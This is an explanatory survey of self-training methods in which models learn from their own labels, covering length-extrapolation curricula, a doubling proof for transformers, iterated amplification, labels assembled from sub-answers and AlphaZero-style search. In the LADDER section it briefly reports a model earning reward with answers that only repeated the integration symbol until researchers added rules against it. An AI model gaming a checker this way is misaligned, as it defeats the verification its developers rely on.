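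One way to correct a model's persistent mistakes is to find them and train it on the right answers. Vejendla (2025) does this in *Teaching by Failure* with a method called *counter-example-driven curricula*. In each of five rounds, a generator produces 50,000 problems, the model answers them, and a program checks the answers. The problems the model got wrong are then added to the training data with their correct answers. Lee and colleagues' filters, by contrast, select problems that the model has probably solved.

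The model started with sums of up to three digits and reached 0.61 on a summary score for accuracy at longer, unseen lengths. Training on longer sums in fixed stages gave 0.15, and training on the original sums alone gave 0.02. In the first round, 65% of the model's failures involved a single carry. In the second, 55% involved several carries, and in the third, 45% were answers of the wrong length. The training data therefore kept moving to whatever the model was currently bad at, which a filter that keeps only likely successes can't do.

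For addition, the method still relies partly on a hand-made measure of difficulty, because the generator draws from a range of lengths that widens each round. Vejendla presents the method as free of such measures.

An error avalanche can't start with this method, because no self-generated label enters the training data. But the method needs a source of correct answers, which for addition was Python's built-in arithmetic. Anyone with such a program doesn't need the model's labels. For problems that nobody can solve reliably, the method needs the right answers as well as a way to detect wrong ones.

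### How large a step is safe

Lee and colleagues use the term *safe range* for the levels at which a model is still accurate enough to label new problems. They measured how many lengths beyond its training data a model could solve with more than 99% accuracy. In copying and reverse addition, that number grew roughly linearly from round to round, even though each round added only one new length.

If the safe range grows, the steps can grow too. Suppose the range is always 10% of the current length. The model can then go from 20 digits to 22 in one round, and later from 50 to 55. It gets from 16 digits to 100 in 20 rounds, compared with 84 rounds if each step adds one digit.

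Lee and colleagues tried such an accelerated schedule. In each round, they drew new problems from every length at which the current model scored above 99%. The models then needed far fewer rounds to reach a given length in both copying and reverse addition. With a faster schedule for multiplication, they reached 10-by-10 digits in 19 rounds instead of 41. On reverse addition, pretrained Llama language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters advanced even faster than the 14-million-parameter model, and the 3-billion-parameter model extrapolated further than the 1-billion-parameter one.

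However, finding out where a model scores above 99% requires the true answers. The model still produced all the labels for copying and reverse addition, but the true answers determined which problems it labelled. The researchers acknowledge that a practical version would need some substitute for test accuracy. In the abstract of the published paper, Lee and colleagues report "exponential improvements" across rounds. For these two tasks, that pace depended on the true answers, which a developer would not have when working on problems without trusted labels.

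Even a step of one digit is not always safe. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the forward-addition experiment with a model of the same size, steps of one digit and the same length filter. The model learned nine-digit sums in the first round and got no further in the remaining 15. From ten digits on, most of its labels were wrong but had the right number of digits, so the filter let them through and *a*/*b* in the formula was close to 1.

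Shin and colleagues' replication used a seed set of 250,000 sums of three to seven digits, while Lee and colleagues had used 2 million sums of one to ten digits. It also used a quarter as many examples in each training step. Either difference could have left the model with a smaller safe range, but Shin and colleagues did not test which one mattered. They conclude that the method depends on how far a model generalises beyond its training, which is hard to know in advance. The result shows at least that the length filter does not work for every small transformer that learns addition.

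The other tasks fit the same explanation. In one, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The initial model already solved 59.8% of strings longer than those in its seed set, and training on its own unfiltered labels raised this to 75.9%. In another, the model had to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. The initial model, trained only on single rooms, solved no larger grids, and it still solved none after twelve rounds of training on its own labels.

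Correct labels alone don't guarantee unlimited progress either. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analysed a loop in which a verifier accepts only correct answers. If the model solves a share *x* of *n* problems, about *nx* labels remain for training. Leaving out some small terms, their lower bound on the next model's accuracy is

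next accuracy ≥ 1 − *γ* − *K*/√(*nx*)

Here *γ* is the share of questions that are unusually hard for the model, and *K* is a constant that depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee has to be. A better model gets more of its answers accepted, and the extra data improves the next model.

Suppose *γ* is 0 and *K*/√*n* is 0.1. A model that starts at 20% accuracy is then guaranteed at least 78% after one round and 89% after two, and the guarantee barely rises after that. If the model starts below about 1%, the bound is lower than its starting accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement. Real models may do better in both cases, because this is only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues also derive conditions under which working from easy to hard gives a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture. One is that neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty.

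All these schedules assume that someone can produce new problems and rank them by difficulty. A short program can generate a sum of any length or a maze of any size, and Lee and colleagues' models never had to write a problem themselves. Where difficulty is hard to measure, a batch meant to be slightly harder may include problems far outside the safe range. Self-training also depends on the form of the answer. When the models had to multiply without writing intermediate steps, they generalised too poorly to longer numbers for the loop to start.

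If researchers understand a task well enough, they may be able to choose large increases in difficulty in advance instead of using test accuracy to find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes such a schedule, in which the model labels problems twice as long as those in the stage before.

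## A proof that a transformer can repeatedly double the problem length it solves

In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that a very simple transformer can double the problem length it solves in each round of self-training, up to the longest the task allows. Experiments by Lee and colleagues prompted the work. The self-training needs no filter for wrong labels because, under the proof's assumptions, the model never produces any.

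### The task

In a *state-tracking* problem, something starts in a known state, a list of actions changes it, and the model writes the state after every action. Following a chess game from its list of moves is one example. The proof uses a version called LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), which Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*. Here is a small problem with three possible states, 1, 2 and 3:

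- *q* is the result of swapping 1 and 2, applied to *p*.
- *r* is the result of rotating (1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 becomes 1), applied to *q*.
- *s* is the result of swapping 1 and 3, applied to *r*.
- *p* = 1.

The model should write *q* = 2, *r* = 3, *s* = 1. This problem has length 3. Each problem uses a new random choice of variable names. No name appears twice in a chain, so the number of available names limits the length.

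At each step, the model has to find the right information and then use it. For example, after writing *q* = 2, it has to find the action that applies to *q* and the current state, 2, then apply the action to get 3. *Attention*, the part of a transformer that retrieves information, does the finding. It gives every clause a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes the clauses in those proportions. A *feed-forward network* then computes the new state from this mixture. Applying the action is the same at any length, so a longer problem only makes the retrieval harder.

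The actions in the example are *permutations*, which rearrange the states. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, then with five or more states, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can find the final state of arbitrarily long chains without writing the intermediate states.

### Why some chains generalise further than others

Suppose the states are instead the hours on a six-hour clock, and every action moves the hand forward by some number of hours. For any two states, exactly one action leads from the first to the second. For instance, only "forward three" leads from 2 to 5.

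For tasks like this, Huang and colleagues prove that a model trained on one-step and two-step problems with true labels can solve much longer ones without self-training. The length it can solve grows like *d*^*c*, where *d* is the number of distinct symbols in the model's vocabulary and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. If *c* were one half and *d* were 10,000, that length would be roughly 100 steps, ignoring constant factors.

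Permutations are harder because different permutations can give the same answer. Of the 120 permutations of five states, for example, 24 take state 2 to state 3. The model can therefore attend to the wrong clause, retrieve the wrong action and still output the right answer. Training penalises only wrong answers, so the model can reach a low loss while some attention remains on these wrong clauses, called *distractors*.

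This leftover attention does little harm in short problems, but it grows with length. Suppose irrelevant clauses receive 1% of the attention. If there are twice as many of them and each keeps its relative pull, they receive about 2%. With 1,024 times as many, they receive 91%, leaving only 9% for the two clauses that the next step needs. If the irrelevant clauses had started with one millionth of the attention, the same increase would give them only 0.1%. How far a model generalises therefore depends on the share of attention on the two needed clauses, which the paper calls *attention concentration*.

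The number of distractors doesn't fully explain the difference between the two tasks. A randomly chosen action leads to the right next state one time in five with permutations of five states, and one time in six on the six-hour clock, because it may happen to be the same action. Huang and colleagues also point to a difference in what the feed-forward network learns. On the clock, the action and the current state contribute equally to the answer. With permutations, the action provides nearly all the support for the right answer, and the state mostly rules out wrong ones. This makes it harder for training to keep the two retrievals in balance.

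The paper's introduction describes permutation training as generalising "only" by a constant factor. The theorem shows that the model generalises to at least twice its training length, but not that it fails beyond that. The researchers say only that a longer range is difficult to prove directly.

### The doubling theorem

The procedure for permutations begins with true labels and then switches to the model's own:

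1. The feed-forward network trains on one-step problems with true labels, while attention stays uniform. After this it never changes.
2. Attention trains on two-step problems with true labels. The model can now solve four steps.
3. The model labels four-step problems, and attention trains on those labels. The model can now solve eight steps.
4. The length doubles and step 3 repeats.

The theorem states that for every *k* from 1 up to the limit set by the number of variable names, a model trained in this way up to length 2^*k* solves problems of length 2^(*k*+1), with

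accuracy = 1 − 1/poly(*d*)

where poly(*d*) stands for some fixed power of *d*.

Going from length 2 to length 1,024 takes nine doublings. Training on true labels at length 2 produces the first, and eight rounds of self-training produce the rest, the last on problems of length 512. Adding one step at a time would take 1,022 extensions. Ten more doublings would take the length past a million. The longest possible chain is proportional to *d*, so the model reaches it after about log *d* stages.

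The number of stages is small, but a stage can be long. The theorem allows the number of training steps in each stage to grow as an unspecified power of *d*.

### What stops errors from compounding

In the proof, the model labels *greedily*, meaning it always writes the answer that is most probable under its own predictions. The whole trace is therefore correct if the correct answer has the highest probability at every step, even if that probability is only 60%. If the model instead sampled each answer from its own probabilities and gave the correct one 99.9% at every step, only about 36% of its 1,024-step traces would be free of mistakes.

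The proof shows that the correct answer keeps the highest probability when the length doubles. The self-generated labels are therefore identical to the true ones, and training makes the same updates it would make with true labels. The label error rate in the recursion from the first section is zero at every level, regardless of how many new errors each old one would cause. The exponential error growth that Kumar and colleagues constructed for shifting data cannot occur here because there are no initial errors to multiply.

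Greedy labelling would not help a model that was confidently wrong. The proof excludes this case because the feed-forward network has learned the result of every action on every state from true labels, and self-training does not change it, so only the retrieval can get worse. The proof shows that even in an especially confusing arrangement, where all the other actions support the same wrong answer, the correct answer still scores highest as long as little attention goes to those actions.

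Retraining keeps that stray attention small. With Huang and colleagues' example values, at most about 0.25% of attention at the second step of a problem is on irrelevant clauses when a stage ends. A problem twice as long has twice as many irrelevant clauses, and the answers the model writes along the way add more. The stray share could reach 1% by the last steps, which is still low enough for the model to give the right answer. Training on the new length brings the share back to 0.25% before the next doubling. Without this training, the share would keep growing and the labels would eventually be wrong.

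Each stage therefore trains until the loss falls below the same fixed threshold, a negative power of *d*, before the next begins. If a stage stopped early, the next doubling would start with more stray attention than the proof allows.

Another reason errors can't build up is that, in the proof, the model trains only on the second state in each trace, although it labels problems of length 2^*k*. A mistake at step 500 would never enter the training data. The second state is enough because the model retrieves information the same way at every step, by matching variable names, and every name appears at that position in some problem. The longer problems contribute more irrelevant clauses for attention to learn to ignore.

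The theorem is mainly about how far a model can generalise from correct labels. It describes a loop in which the model always stays accurate enough to label the next level perfectly. It doesn't establish how many labels could be wrong before such a loop fails.

### Experiments with permutations of five states

Huang and colleagues also ran the loop on a one-layer transformer with two *attention heads*, retrieval units that work side by side. They first trained it on five-step problems with true labels. On the six-hour clock, the model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, but its range was much shorter on permutations of five states, known as *S*₅.

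They then had the permutation model label ten-step problems, retrained it on those labels, and repeated this at 20 and 40 steps. After three rounds, it was also nearly perfect up to 160 steps, four times the length of the longest problems it had trained on. It received no true labels for problems longer than five steps.

The experiment was more demanding than the theorem in two ways. The model trained on every step of its traces, so mistakes in later steps could have entered the data. In the tests, it also had to work from its own earlier answers, and a problem counted as solved only if every state was right. The researchers report accuracy but no label error rates, so we can't tell whether the labels were all correct or the model succeeded despite a few wrong ones.

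The researchers took the models trained on five-step problems and measured their attention on problems of 10 and 20 steps. With permutations, attention to the required action fell as the problems grew longer, especially for actions late in the list. On the clock it stayed fairly steady. Both results fit the theory. But attention to the current state was stable with permutations and fell sharply on the clock, where accuracy hardly suffered. The researchers conjecture that finding the right action matters most. If so, the total share of attention on the two clauses is too crude a measure.

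### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on a highly simplified model and training process:

- The transformer has one layer and no position signals. It also reads each clause as a single unit, so it doesn't have to work out where a clause begins or ends.
- Training can change only two of the 25 blocks in the attention matrix. These two compare the variable in the latest answer with the variable that each action applies to, and with the variable in each answer so far. The researchers have thus already decided what the model compares, and it only has to learn to match names.
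- The feed-forward network and attention train separately.
- Each update uses the exact average over all possible problems, so there are no errors from limited data.
- The vocabulary grows without limit while the number of states and actions stays far smaller. The theorem therefore gives no accuracy figure for a vocabulary of any particular size.
- Accuracy is an average over single steps, each measured with all earlier answers correct. A high score of this kind can coexist with many flawed traces, as in the 99.9% example. The error bound in the proof can be made small enough to cover whole traces, but the theorem does not state this.

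Language models meet almost none of these conditions. They have many layers, and most use position signals, which Huang and colleagues consider a plausible cause of failure at unfamiliar lengths.

The most important difference for label errors is probably that the proof uses a fixed one-step rule. A language model working on a mathematics problem has not learned a complete table of steps from true labels, and training on its own answers can change the parameters that carry out its steps. Greedy labelling does not remove self-consistent errors in these steps.

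A developer can't count on doubling the problem length either. Shin and colleagues' addition models that stalled when the schedule added one digit per round also gained at most one digit when it added two per round.

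## Labels for hard problems assembled from answers to easier parts

A model that can't add two 20-digit numbers may add two 5-digit numbers almost perfectly. If someone splits the long sum into short ones and joins the short answers, the result can serve as the label for the long sum. The model then only has to solve problems within its range. The label error rate depends on how accurately the model solves the parts and whether the method for joining them is correct.

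### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this kind of training for questions that no person can answer or judge alone, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. Their method, *iterated amplification*, works as follows:

1. A person breaks a question into subquestions, for example about each design's cost, usefulness and risks.
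2. Copies of the current model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, in one step.

At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only what the person can answer unaided. Those answers then help the person answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns these too. A second model learns to split questions and combine answers as the person does, and it produces the training data so that the person doesn't have to. The method works only if a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone.

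The researchers tested the method on five computational tasks, with a short program in place of the person. In one task, a permutation rearranges 64 items, and the model must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. To find an item's position after 40 applications, the program queries the model for its position after 20, then for where 20 more would take it from there. For a single application, the program looks up the true answer. The other tasks included finding distances in a network and evaluating chains of assignments.

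The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on true answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of labelled examples.

In the permutation task, a combined answer is correct only if two easier answers are, so the combined answers were slightly less accurate than the model's answers to the easier questions. At worst, the error rate doubles each time the number of applications doubles, so it grows in proportion to the length of the problem, not exponentially. This is the recursion from the first section with *r* = 2, but it has few levels because the program handles two or three applications without help and 63 is only four doublings further on. If the model adds no mistakes of its own, an error rate of 0.1% grows to at most 1.6%.

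Old mistakes also disappeared from the training data, because the researchers discarded each label after the model had trained on it about ten times. Lee and colleagues' loop, by contrast, kept every old batch. In the network task, combining the answers could also expose some errors, because the program compared two candidate first steps and returned a question mark if the answers were inconsistent.

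Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks. The training questions must also cover every kind of subquestion that comes up, and the researchers arranged this coverage by hand.

### When assembled labels beat direct ones

Shin and colleagues examined when this approach works without a person in the loop. In their version, someone supplies a way to split each problem and a rule for combining the answers, and the model trains on the combined answer to the whole problem. The addition models had stalled at nine digits when they labelled whole sums, but with this method they reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at every length.

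Their error bound uses two quantities, both measured on the labels that pass the filter:

- **Component error** is the share of labels for which the model got at least one part wrong.
- **Rule error** is the share of labels that would be wrong even if the model got every part right.

The bound is

label error rate ≤ component error + rule error

A label assembled from answers to easier parts can be wrong only if at least one of those answers is wrong or the rule for combining them fails. This holds whether or not errors in different parts are independent.

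Assembled labels are more accurate than direct ones if component error plus rule error is below the model's error rate when it answers the same problems whole. They can also be more accurate when this condition isn't met. Both kinds of label have to be compared on the problems the filter accepts, because it may keep mostly easy ones.

Suppose a problem has 13 parts, the rule is always valid, and the model gets each part wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent and any wrong part spoils the label, the label error rate is

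1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12.2%

The label error rate ranges from 1%, if the errors always fall on the same problems, to 13%, if they never coincide. Assembled labels are certain to be more accurate if the model gets more than 13% of these problems wrong when it answers them whole. Taking a majority vote on each part before combining the answers could reduce the error further. With three independent answers per part, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the label error rate falls to about 0.4%.

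Under idealised assumptions, Shin and colleagues prove that the retrained model's error on accepted problems is at most twice the label error rate, plus terms for limited data and imperfect training. Better labels lower this bound but don't automatically produce a better model. The guarantee doesn't cover problems that the filter rejected.

### Weak components

In the route-finding task, corridors join rooms in a row. Each room has only one exit, so a program can build the full route by joining the routes through single rooms with the corridor moves. Joining them this way never introduces an error, so every wrong label contains a wrong route through at least one room. Each of twelve rounds added one room.

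The researchers ran this schedule with starting models of different quality. A model that solved 99.4% of single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that solved 79.9% of single rooms ended at 19.4%.

Errors in the labels explain why. In the first round, the weaker model made mistakes in 21.4% of the rooms it labelled. If those mistakes were independent, 38.2% of two-room labels would be wrong, and 38.1% were. By the last round, 77.1% of its 13-room labels were wrong, compared with 4.7% for the stronger model.

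Accurate labels were not enough for the model to solve most of the longest grids. In the main experiment, 93.8% of the 13-room labels in the last round were correct, but the final model solved only 47.0% of 13-room test grids. Because so few labels were wrong, most of those failures must have come from limits in how the model learned and generalised.

### A rule that fails

For addition, the rule splits both numbers into blocks, and the model adds each pair of blocks. For 1160 + 2245, the block sums are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining them gives 33105, but the correct answer is 3405. The rule fails whenever a carry crosses from one block to the next.

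Longer sums have more blocks, so there are more chances for this to happen. Without a filter, 62% of labels for the newest lengths were wrong in the first round and 97% in the last. Nearly all the errors came from the rule, so a better model would have made little difference.

The remedy was a filter that rejected a problem if any block sum except the leftmost had an extra digit. In every round, more than 96% of the remaining labels were correct. Average accuracy on sums of 8 to 23 digits reached 93.7%, compared with 33.5% without the filter.

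This filter removes every sum with a carry across a block boundary, yet the final model could still solve such sums. Carries also occur within blocks, and the model may have learned from these to carry at other positions.

### Answers that no label contains

To find the longest run of a repeated digit, the rule joins two shorter strings and takes the longer of their two runs. It fails when a run continues across the join. For 01111 and 11200, the rule gives a run of four 1s, but the joined string has six. A filter therefore rejects pairs in which the first string ends with the same digit that starts the second.

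After that, the labels are correct if their parts are, but no label can contain a run longer than the longest in its parts. The same limit applies to those parts, so no label ever contains a run longer than the longest in the seed set.

Long runs are rare in random strings, so the gap doesn't show in average accuracy. The final model scored 97.6% on strings of 11 to 83 digits. The researchers then built strings whose longest run crossed the middle. Accuracy fell sharply as that run grew longer than any run in either half, and it was close to zero when the run was three digits longer.

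Shin and colleagues describe this limit formally. Let *C* be a set of answers that the rule can't leave: if the answers to all the parts are in *C*, so is the combined answer. Here, *C* could be all runs of up to five digits. Let *p* be the share of accepted problems whose correct answer lies outside *C*. Then

*p* ≤ rule error + Σᵢ P(the correct answer to part *i* lies outside *C*)

With a sound filter, the rule error is zero. If no part has a run longer than five, the sum is zero as well, so *p* = 0 and no accepted problem requires a longer run.

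Suppose every accepted label is correct and the model could in principle learn the task perfectly. The researchers also prove that never giving an answer outside *C* then raises the lowest achievable training error by exactly *p*. If *p* is 0.1%, a model can fail on every long run while raising its training error by 0.1 percentage points, and if *p* is zero, the failure doesn't raise training error at all.

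Fixing this requires seed problems with longer runs or a better rule. For example, if the model also output the lengths of the runs at both ends of each string, a program could add the lengths of the two that meet at the join. More rounds of the same procedure don't help. A stricter filter can't help either, because filters only remove labels and the necessary ones were never produced. A looser filter would admit strings with long runs across the join, but with the wrong answers.

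Missing coverage did less harm in addition, where the blocks still contained carries. For long runs, the model had to give answers that did not appear in any label.

### Commands and multi-step questions

The researchers also tried the method on language models, using *Bash pipelines*, which are chains of text-processing commands where each command works on the output of the one before. They first trained Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on 119 single commands. A program then joined commands the model predicted into labels for pipelines of two, three and four commands, one length per round.

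After three rounds, the model reached 88% average accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands. When it trained on its direct answers instead, accuracy was at most 11% at any length. Some of the early improvement was only in format, since the initial model had answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command.

The 88% accuracy applies to commands that had appeared in training pipelines. The researchers kept 30 other commands out of the pipelines, though the model still practised them individually. Accuracy fell to 73% when a test pipeline contained one of these 30 and to 46% when it contained only these. The model could still write each command correctly in isolation, so its difficulty was in combining them.

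The share of correct pipeline labels fell from 90.6% to 83.6% and then 80.6%. A separate breakdown in the paper gives 69.7% for four-command labels. In the second and third rounds, the model produced all but the last command together, so errors from the previous round could carry over. Direct labels were far worse, falling from 7.9% correct to 0.5%.

The multi-step questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset that also supplies the decompositions. One example asks when the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died. The model first has to identify George III and then find the year of his death. Its first answer becomes part of the next question, so an early mistake can lead it to look up the wrong person. Models of three sizes each trained on 512 questions per round, with two, three and then four steps:

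| Model size (parameters) | Correct labels in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Two-step accuracy, before and after | Four-step accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 44.8%, 42.3%, 49.9% | 22.4%, 33.8% | 21.4%, 30.4% |
| 4 billion | 60.5%, 63.1%, 65.6% | 34.0%, 50.5% | 31.8%, 45.1% |
| 9 billion | 65.2%, 66.5%, 70.5% | 43.1%, 59.2% | 38.3%, 51.5% |

The smallest model gained the least, but it improved even though at least half of its labels were wrong in every round. Its assembled labels were still much more accurate than its direct labels, of which 28.9% were correct in the first round. The 9-billion-parameter model made little progress with direct labels, even though 53.2% of them were correct at first. This is probably because direct labels mostly repeat the answers a model already gives, while assembled labels differ from those answers where splitting the question helps.

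The labels didn't become less accurate as the questions grew longer. Wrong intermediate answers may have caused fewer wrong labels than the 13-part example suggests. In the last round, 31% to 37% of labels were correct even though a step didn't match the reference answer. However, the scoring was strict and may have rejected correct steps that were worded differently. Three rounds are too few to rule out errors compounding rapidly in later rounds.

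### Splitting the problem at test time instead

Anyone who can split a problem for training could instead split it when the answer is needed and skip the training. Shin and colleagues tested this. On Bash pipelines, the initial model scored 94.9% when it handled one command at a time, while the final model scored 88.1% when it answered in one pass. On grids of 2 to 13 rooms, the scores were 88.6% and 80.9%. In these tasks, training mostly taught the model to solve in one pass problems it could already solve in parts.

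Addition gives better evidence of a new ability. Splitting sums at test time gave 23.2% accuracy because the rule fails when digits carry, while the final model scored 93.7% without splitting. On four-step questions, the final 9-billion-parameter model also scored higher, at 51.5%, than the initial model given decompositions, at 43.9%.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

In the form of *reinforcement learning* used here, a model generates several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. If none is correct, the model has nothing to learn from. Assembled labels can help the model start producing some correct answers, even when many of the labels are wrong.

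In one experiment, a small transformer was first trained to apply one or two operations to a string, then had to apply five in order. With reinforcement learning alone, the model never produced a correct answer in 80 million characters of output. The researchers then briefly trained the initial model on 512 labels assembled from answers to easier parts, 77% of which were correct. This raised its accuracy to 11.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 19.2% after 40 million characters.

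On Python programs, 94.1% of the assembled labels were correct, but reinforcement learning also worked without them. The labels mainly saved computation. With them, accuracy reached 55.6% using half the generation budget, compared with 54.3% for reinforcement learning alone using the full budget.

Wrong labels matter less here because the later rewards depend on true answers, so a label only has to make correct attempts more likely. The same labels would be riskier if the model had nothing else to learn from. The gain on strings was also modest, since the initial model already scored 77.3% when it applied the operations one at a time.

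### Where the parts come from

In all of Shin and colleagues' experiments, the decompositions came from the task's structure or from the dataset. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, instead had a model write easier versions of integration problems it couldn't solve. The model practises on the easier versions by reinforcement learning, and answers that pass a numerical check earn a reward. The method doesn't combine those answers into a label for the original problem.

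A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 1% to 82% on 100 test problems after training on about 5,000 variants of ten other problems. When it trained on the ten originals alone, its score never exceeded 3% and then fell to zero. But the researchers had chosen test problems that the initial model couldn't solve, so its starting score was low by design. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of easier problems from the benefit of having 500 times as many.

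A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 50% to 73% on the 2025 MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, scored against the official solutions. This is better evidence that the practice helped, although the exam has only 20 questions. Training on variants of the questions the model had missed raised its score to 90%, but the researchers counted a missed question as solved if any attempt during that training passed the numerical check.

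The check was approximate. It compared an answer with the integral over five short intervals and allowed a 1% difference. Early versions accepted answers that just repeated the integration symbol, so the researchers added rules against such tricks. The model was also unreliable at producing easier problems. About 8% of the variants in the Llama experiment were effectively unsolvable, and many more were harder than the problems they came from. These wasted computation but mostly did no other harm, because a model gets no reward for problems it can't solve.

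In *VERIFY-RL*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-written subproblems in differentiation were easier than the original problem, had solutions that contributed to the original's, and followed from a rule of calculus. They report that 21.6% failed at least one of these tests. With subproblems taken directly from the rules, accuracy on the hardest problems rose from 32% to 68%. But differentiation is an unusually favourable case, because its rules specify both the parts and how to combine them.

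Where no such rules exist, developers can test whether a decomposition is useful. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model splits problems with known answers into easier subproblems. The method keeps a set of subproblems only if at least one student model is more accurate on the original problem when shown them with their solutions. This test requires a correct answer to the original problem, but not to every subproblem.

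*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) addresses model-generated subtasks that have no known answers. The same model learns to split tasks, solve the parts and grade the results. The method scored 5.4 and 13.1 points above earlier methods on two sets of text-based tasks. Because the same parameters produce both the answer and its grade, an error in what the model has learned could affect both.

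## Board games in which search and the rules supply the labels

The rules of a board game decide who won, so no model has to grade the outcome. But the rules don't show which moves were good. Programs that teach themselves such games therefore get a second kind of label from a search, which looks ahead from a position and usually finds a better move than the model would pick without searching.

### Expert iteration

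Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named this method *expert iteration*. A neural network, the *apprentice*, chooses moves quickly. A tree search, the *expert*, is far slower but stronger, because it tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. A round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how much it favours each move.
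3. A new apprentice trains to reproduce those preferences.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger too.

Progress in each round depends on how much better the search plays than the network alone, and on how much of that advantage the network can learn. Researchers later alternated search and training in the same way for formal proofs, with a proof checker in place of the game's rules.

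DeepMind developed the same idea independently and built its Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) on it. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that started with random parameters and learned without any human games. Its search both chose the moves in the self-play games and labelled them. AlphaZero then applied the method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

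### One position, step by step

AlphaGo Zero's network produces a probability for each legal move and a *value* for the position, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). Its search, *Monte Carlo tree search*, runs many short simulations. Each one follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates that position's value, and the search includes the estimate in the running average for every move on the path. If the game has ended, the rules give the exact value instead.

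At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest score:

score = average value + *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of simulations so far from this position, and *n* is the number that tried this move. The real program multiplies the second term by an adjustable constant, which is 1 in this example. The second term is larger for moves with a higher *P*, and it shrinks as the search tries them.

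Take an invented position with three legal moves, after 1,600 simulations:

| Move | Network's probability | Average value | Simulations | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.18 | 200 | 12.5% |
| B | 10% | 0.30 | 1,360 | 85% |
| C | 30% | 0.01 | 40 | 2.5% |

The network gives A the highest probability, so the search tries A first. But the positions after B turn out better, so most of the later simulations go there. By the end, all three moves score about 0.30. A's score, for example, is 0.18 plus a second term of 0.6 × 40/201, or about 0.12. The shares of simulations become the *move label*, which trains the network to give B 85% instead of 10%.

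The program plays B, blunders forty moves later and loses. The *result label* for the position is therefore −1, and training lowers the network's value for it.

### What each label gets right

A game's result is known exactly, but it can be the wrong label for a position in that game. For example, a player may make a winning move and then lose because of a later blunder. Over many games, these errors partly cancel out. AlphaGo Zero's training minimises the squared difference between the predicted value and the result, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. If the player to move wins 65% of games from similar positions and loses the rest, the best prediction is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. The network therefore learns how games end between players of its current strength, which may differ from how they would end with perfect play.

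In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured that difference in Connect Four, where an exact solver can evaluate every position. Their AlphaZero-style program chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5% of the time. Each of its 60 self-play games contained at least one mistake by this standard, although some mistakes may only have been slower wins, since the solver's scores also reward speed. In one game they examined closely, the position switched repeatedly between won, drawn and lost, so the game's final result can't be the right label for every position in it.

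Some of AlphaGo Zero's result labels could be wrong because they depended on the program's own estimates. To save computation, it resigned games that its search evaluated as lost. Silver and colleagues had it play 10% of games to the end regardless, and used those games to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

The move label is always an estimate, because the search examines only some continuations and relies on the network to evaluate them. It still contains useful information about moves that the search did not choose. A network that Anthony and colleagues trained on each move's share of the search's simulations was about 50 points stronger on the *Elo scale* than one trained on the chosen moves alone, which gives it roughly a 57% chance of winning a game between them. These shares differ from the network's own probabilities wherever looking ahead changes the estimate, whereas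 the probabilities in Kumar and colleagues' experiments only repeated the classifier's outputs.

### How much the search adds

Search improves on the network's choices because positions later in the game are often easier to judge, and near the end the rules determine the result. Averaging many estimates also cancels some of the network's errors, provided they aren't all in the same direction.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. They first trained a network on about 400,000 moves from a plain search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. A search guided by the network beat the plain search in 97% of games. Using the network halved the search's speed, but using the same extra time to double the number of plain simulations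 gave a win rate of only 56%.

The program went on to label nearly 8 million positions. MoHex had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009, and the new program played an earlier version of it, MoHex 1.0. The new program won 75.3% of games when both used 10,000 simulations, and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. The games were on a small 9×9 board, and the researchers could not test the considerably stronger MoHex 2.0, so it isn't clear that theirs was the best Hex program.

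Silver and colleagues rated several Go programs, giving each five seconds per move except the network playing alone. A program rated 200 Elo points above its opponent has about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
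| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

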